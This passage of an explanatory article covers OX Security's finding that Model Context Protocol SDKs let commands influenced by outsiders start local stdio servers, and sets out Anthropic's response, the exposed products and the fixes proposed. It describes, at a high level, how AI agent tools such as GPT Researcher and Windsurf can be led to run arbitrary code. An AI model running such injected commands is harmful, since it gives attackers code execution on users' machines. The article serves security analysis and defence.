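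OX's best argument is that a fix would do the most good in the SDKs, because tens of thousands of developers use them, most of those developers aren't security specialists, and fixing projects one by one leaves many exposed. OX wanted the SDKs to accept only servers described in a manifest, or to block dangerous commands by default. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists two more proposals: a compulsory "dangerous mode" setting for commands with variable parts, and marketplace rules that require signed manifests from verified developers.

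Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. It told OX that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration "requires explicit user permission". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues more generally that a local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". On this view, an SDK can't protect a user from a program she asked it to start. The policy adds that the stdio connection is not a sandbox, and that whoever runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits.

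Anthropic's argument fits the developer's laptop well. The developer chose to install the database server, and checking its start command wouldn't reveal what the program does later. A list of permitted commands can also fail, as one did in a product among OX's ten findings. But the argument doesn't fit GPT Researcher, where a website visitor supplied the command and the machine's owner approved nothing. It also doesn't fit the code editor Windsurf. OX lists Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says Windsurf was the only editor where the attack needed no action by the user.

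In those two cases the application's maker should have restricted the command, but the SDK made it easy not to. The finding is serious but narrower than "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" suggests, because an application that never lets outsiders influence the command isn't exposed in this way. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* also considers the technical finding narrower than the headline.

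Since the dispute began, Anthropic has updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio servers, but it still leaves responsibility with developers, according to ITPro. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client with one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, warn that it runs code on the user's machine and wait for approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox with minimal access. The July 2026 list of changes contains none of OX's proposed fixes.

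Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so a change to the protocol would now go through a wider group of maintainers. An MCP interest group on security is working on requirements for establishing a server's identity before a client uses it. That could help against impostors, but it wouldn't limit what a server can do.

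The "dangerous mode" setting is the OX proposal closest to what worked on earlier platforms. Fixed commands, such as the one that starts the developer's database server, would keep working. Developers whose applications build commands from outside input would have to turn the setting on, and a reviewer could then search for it. When the setting is off, the SDKs could at first only warn about such commands, then block them a year later, which would give maintained projects time to adapt.
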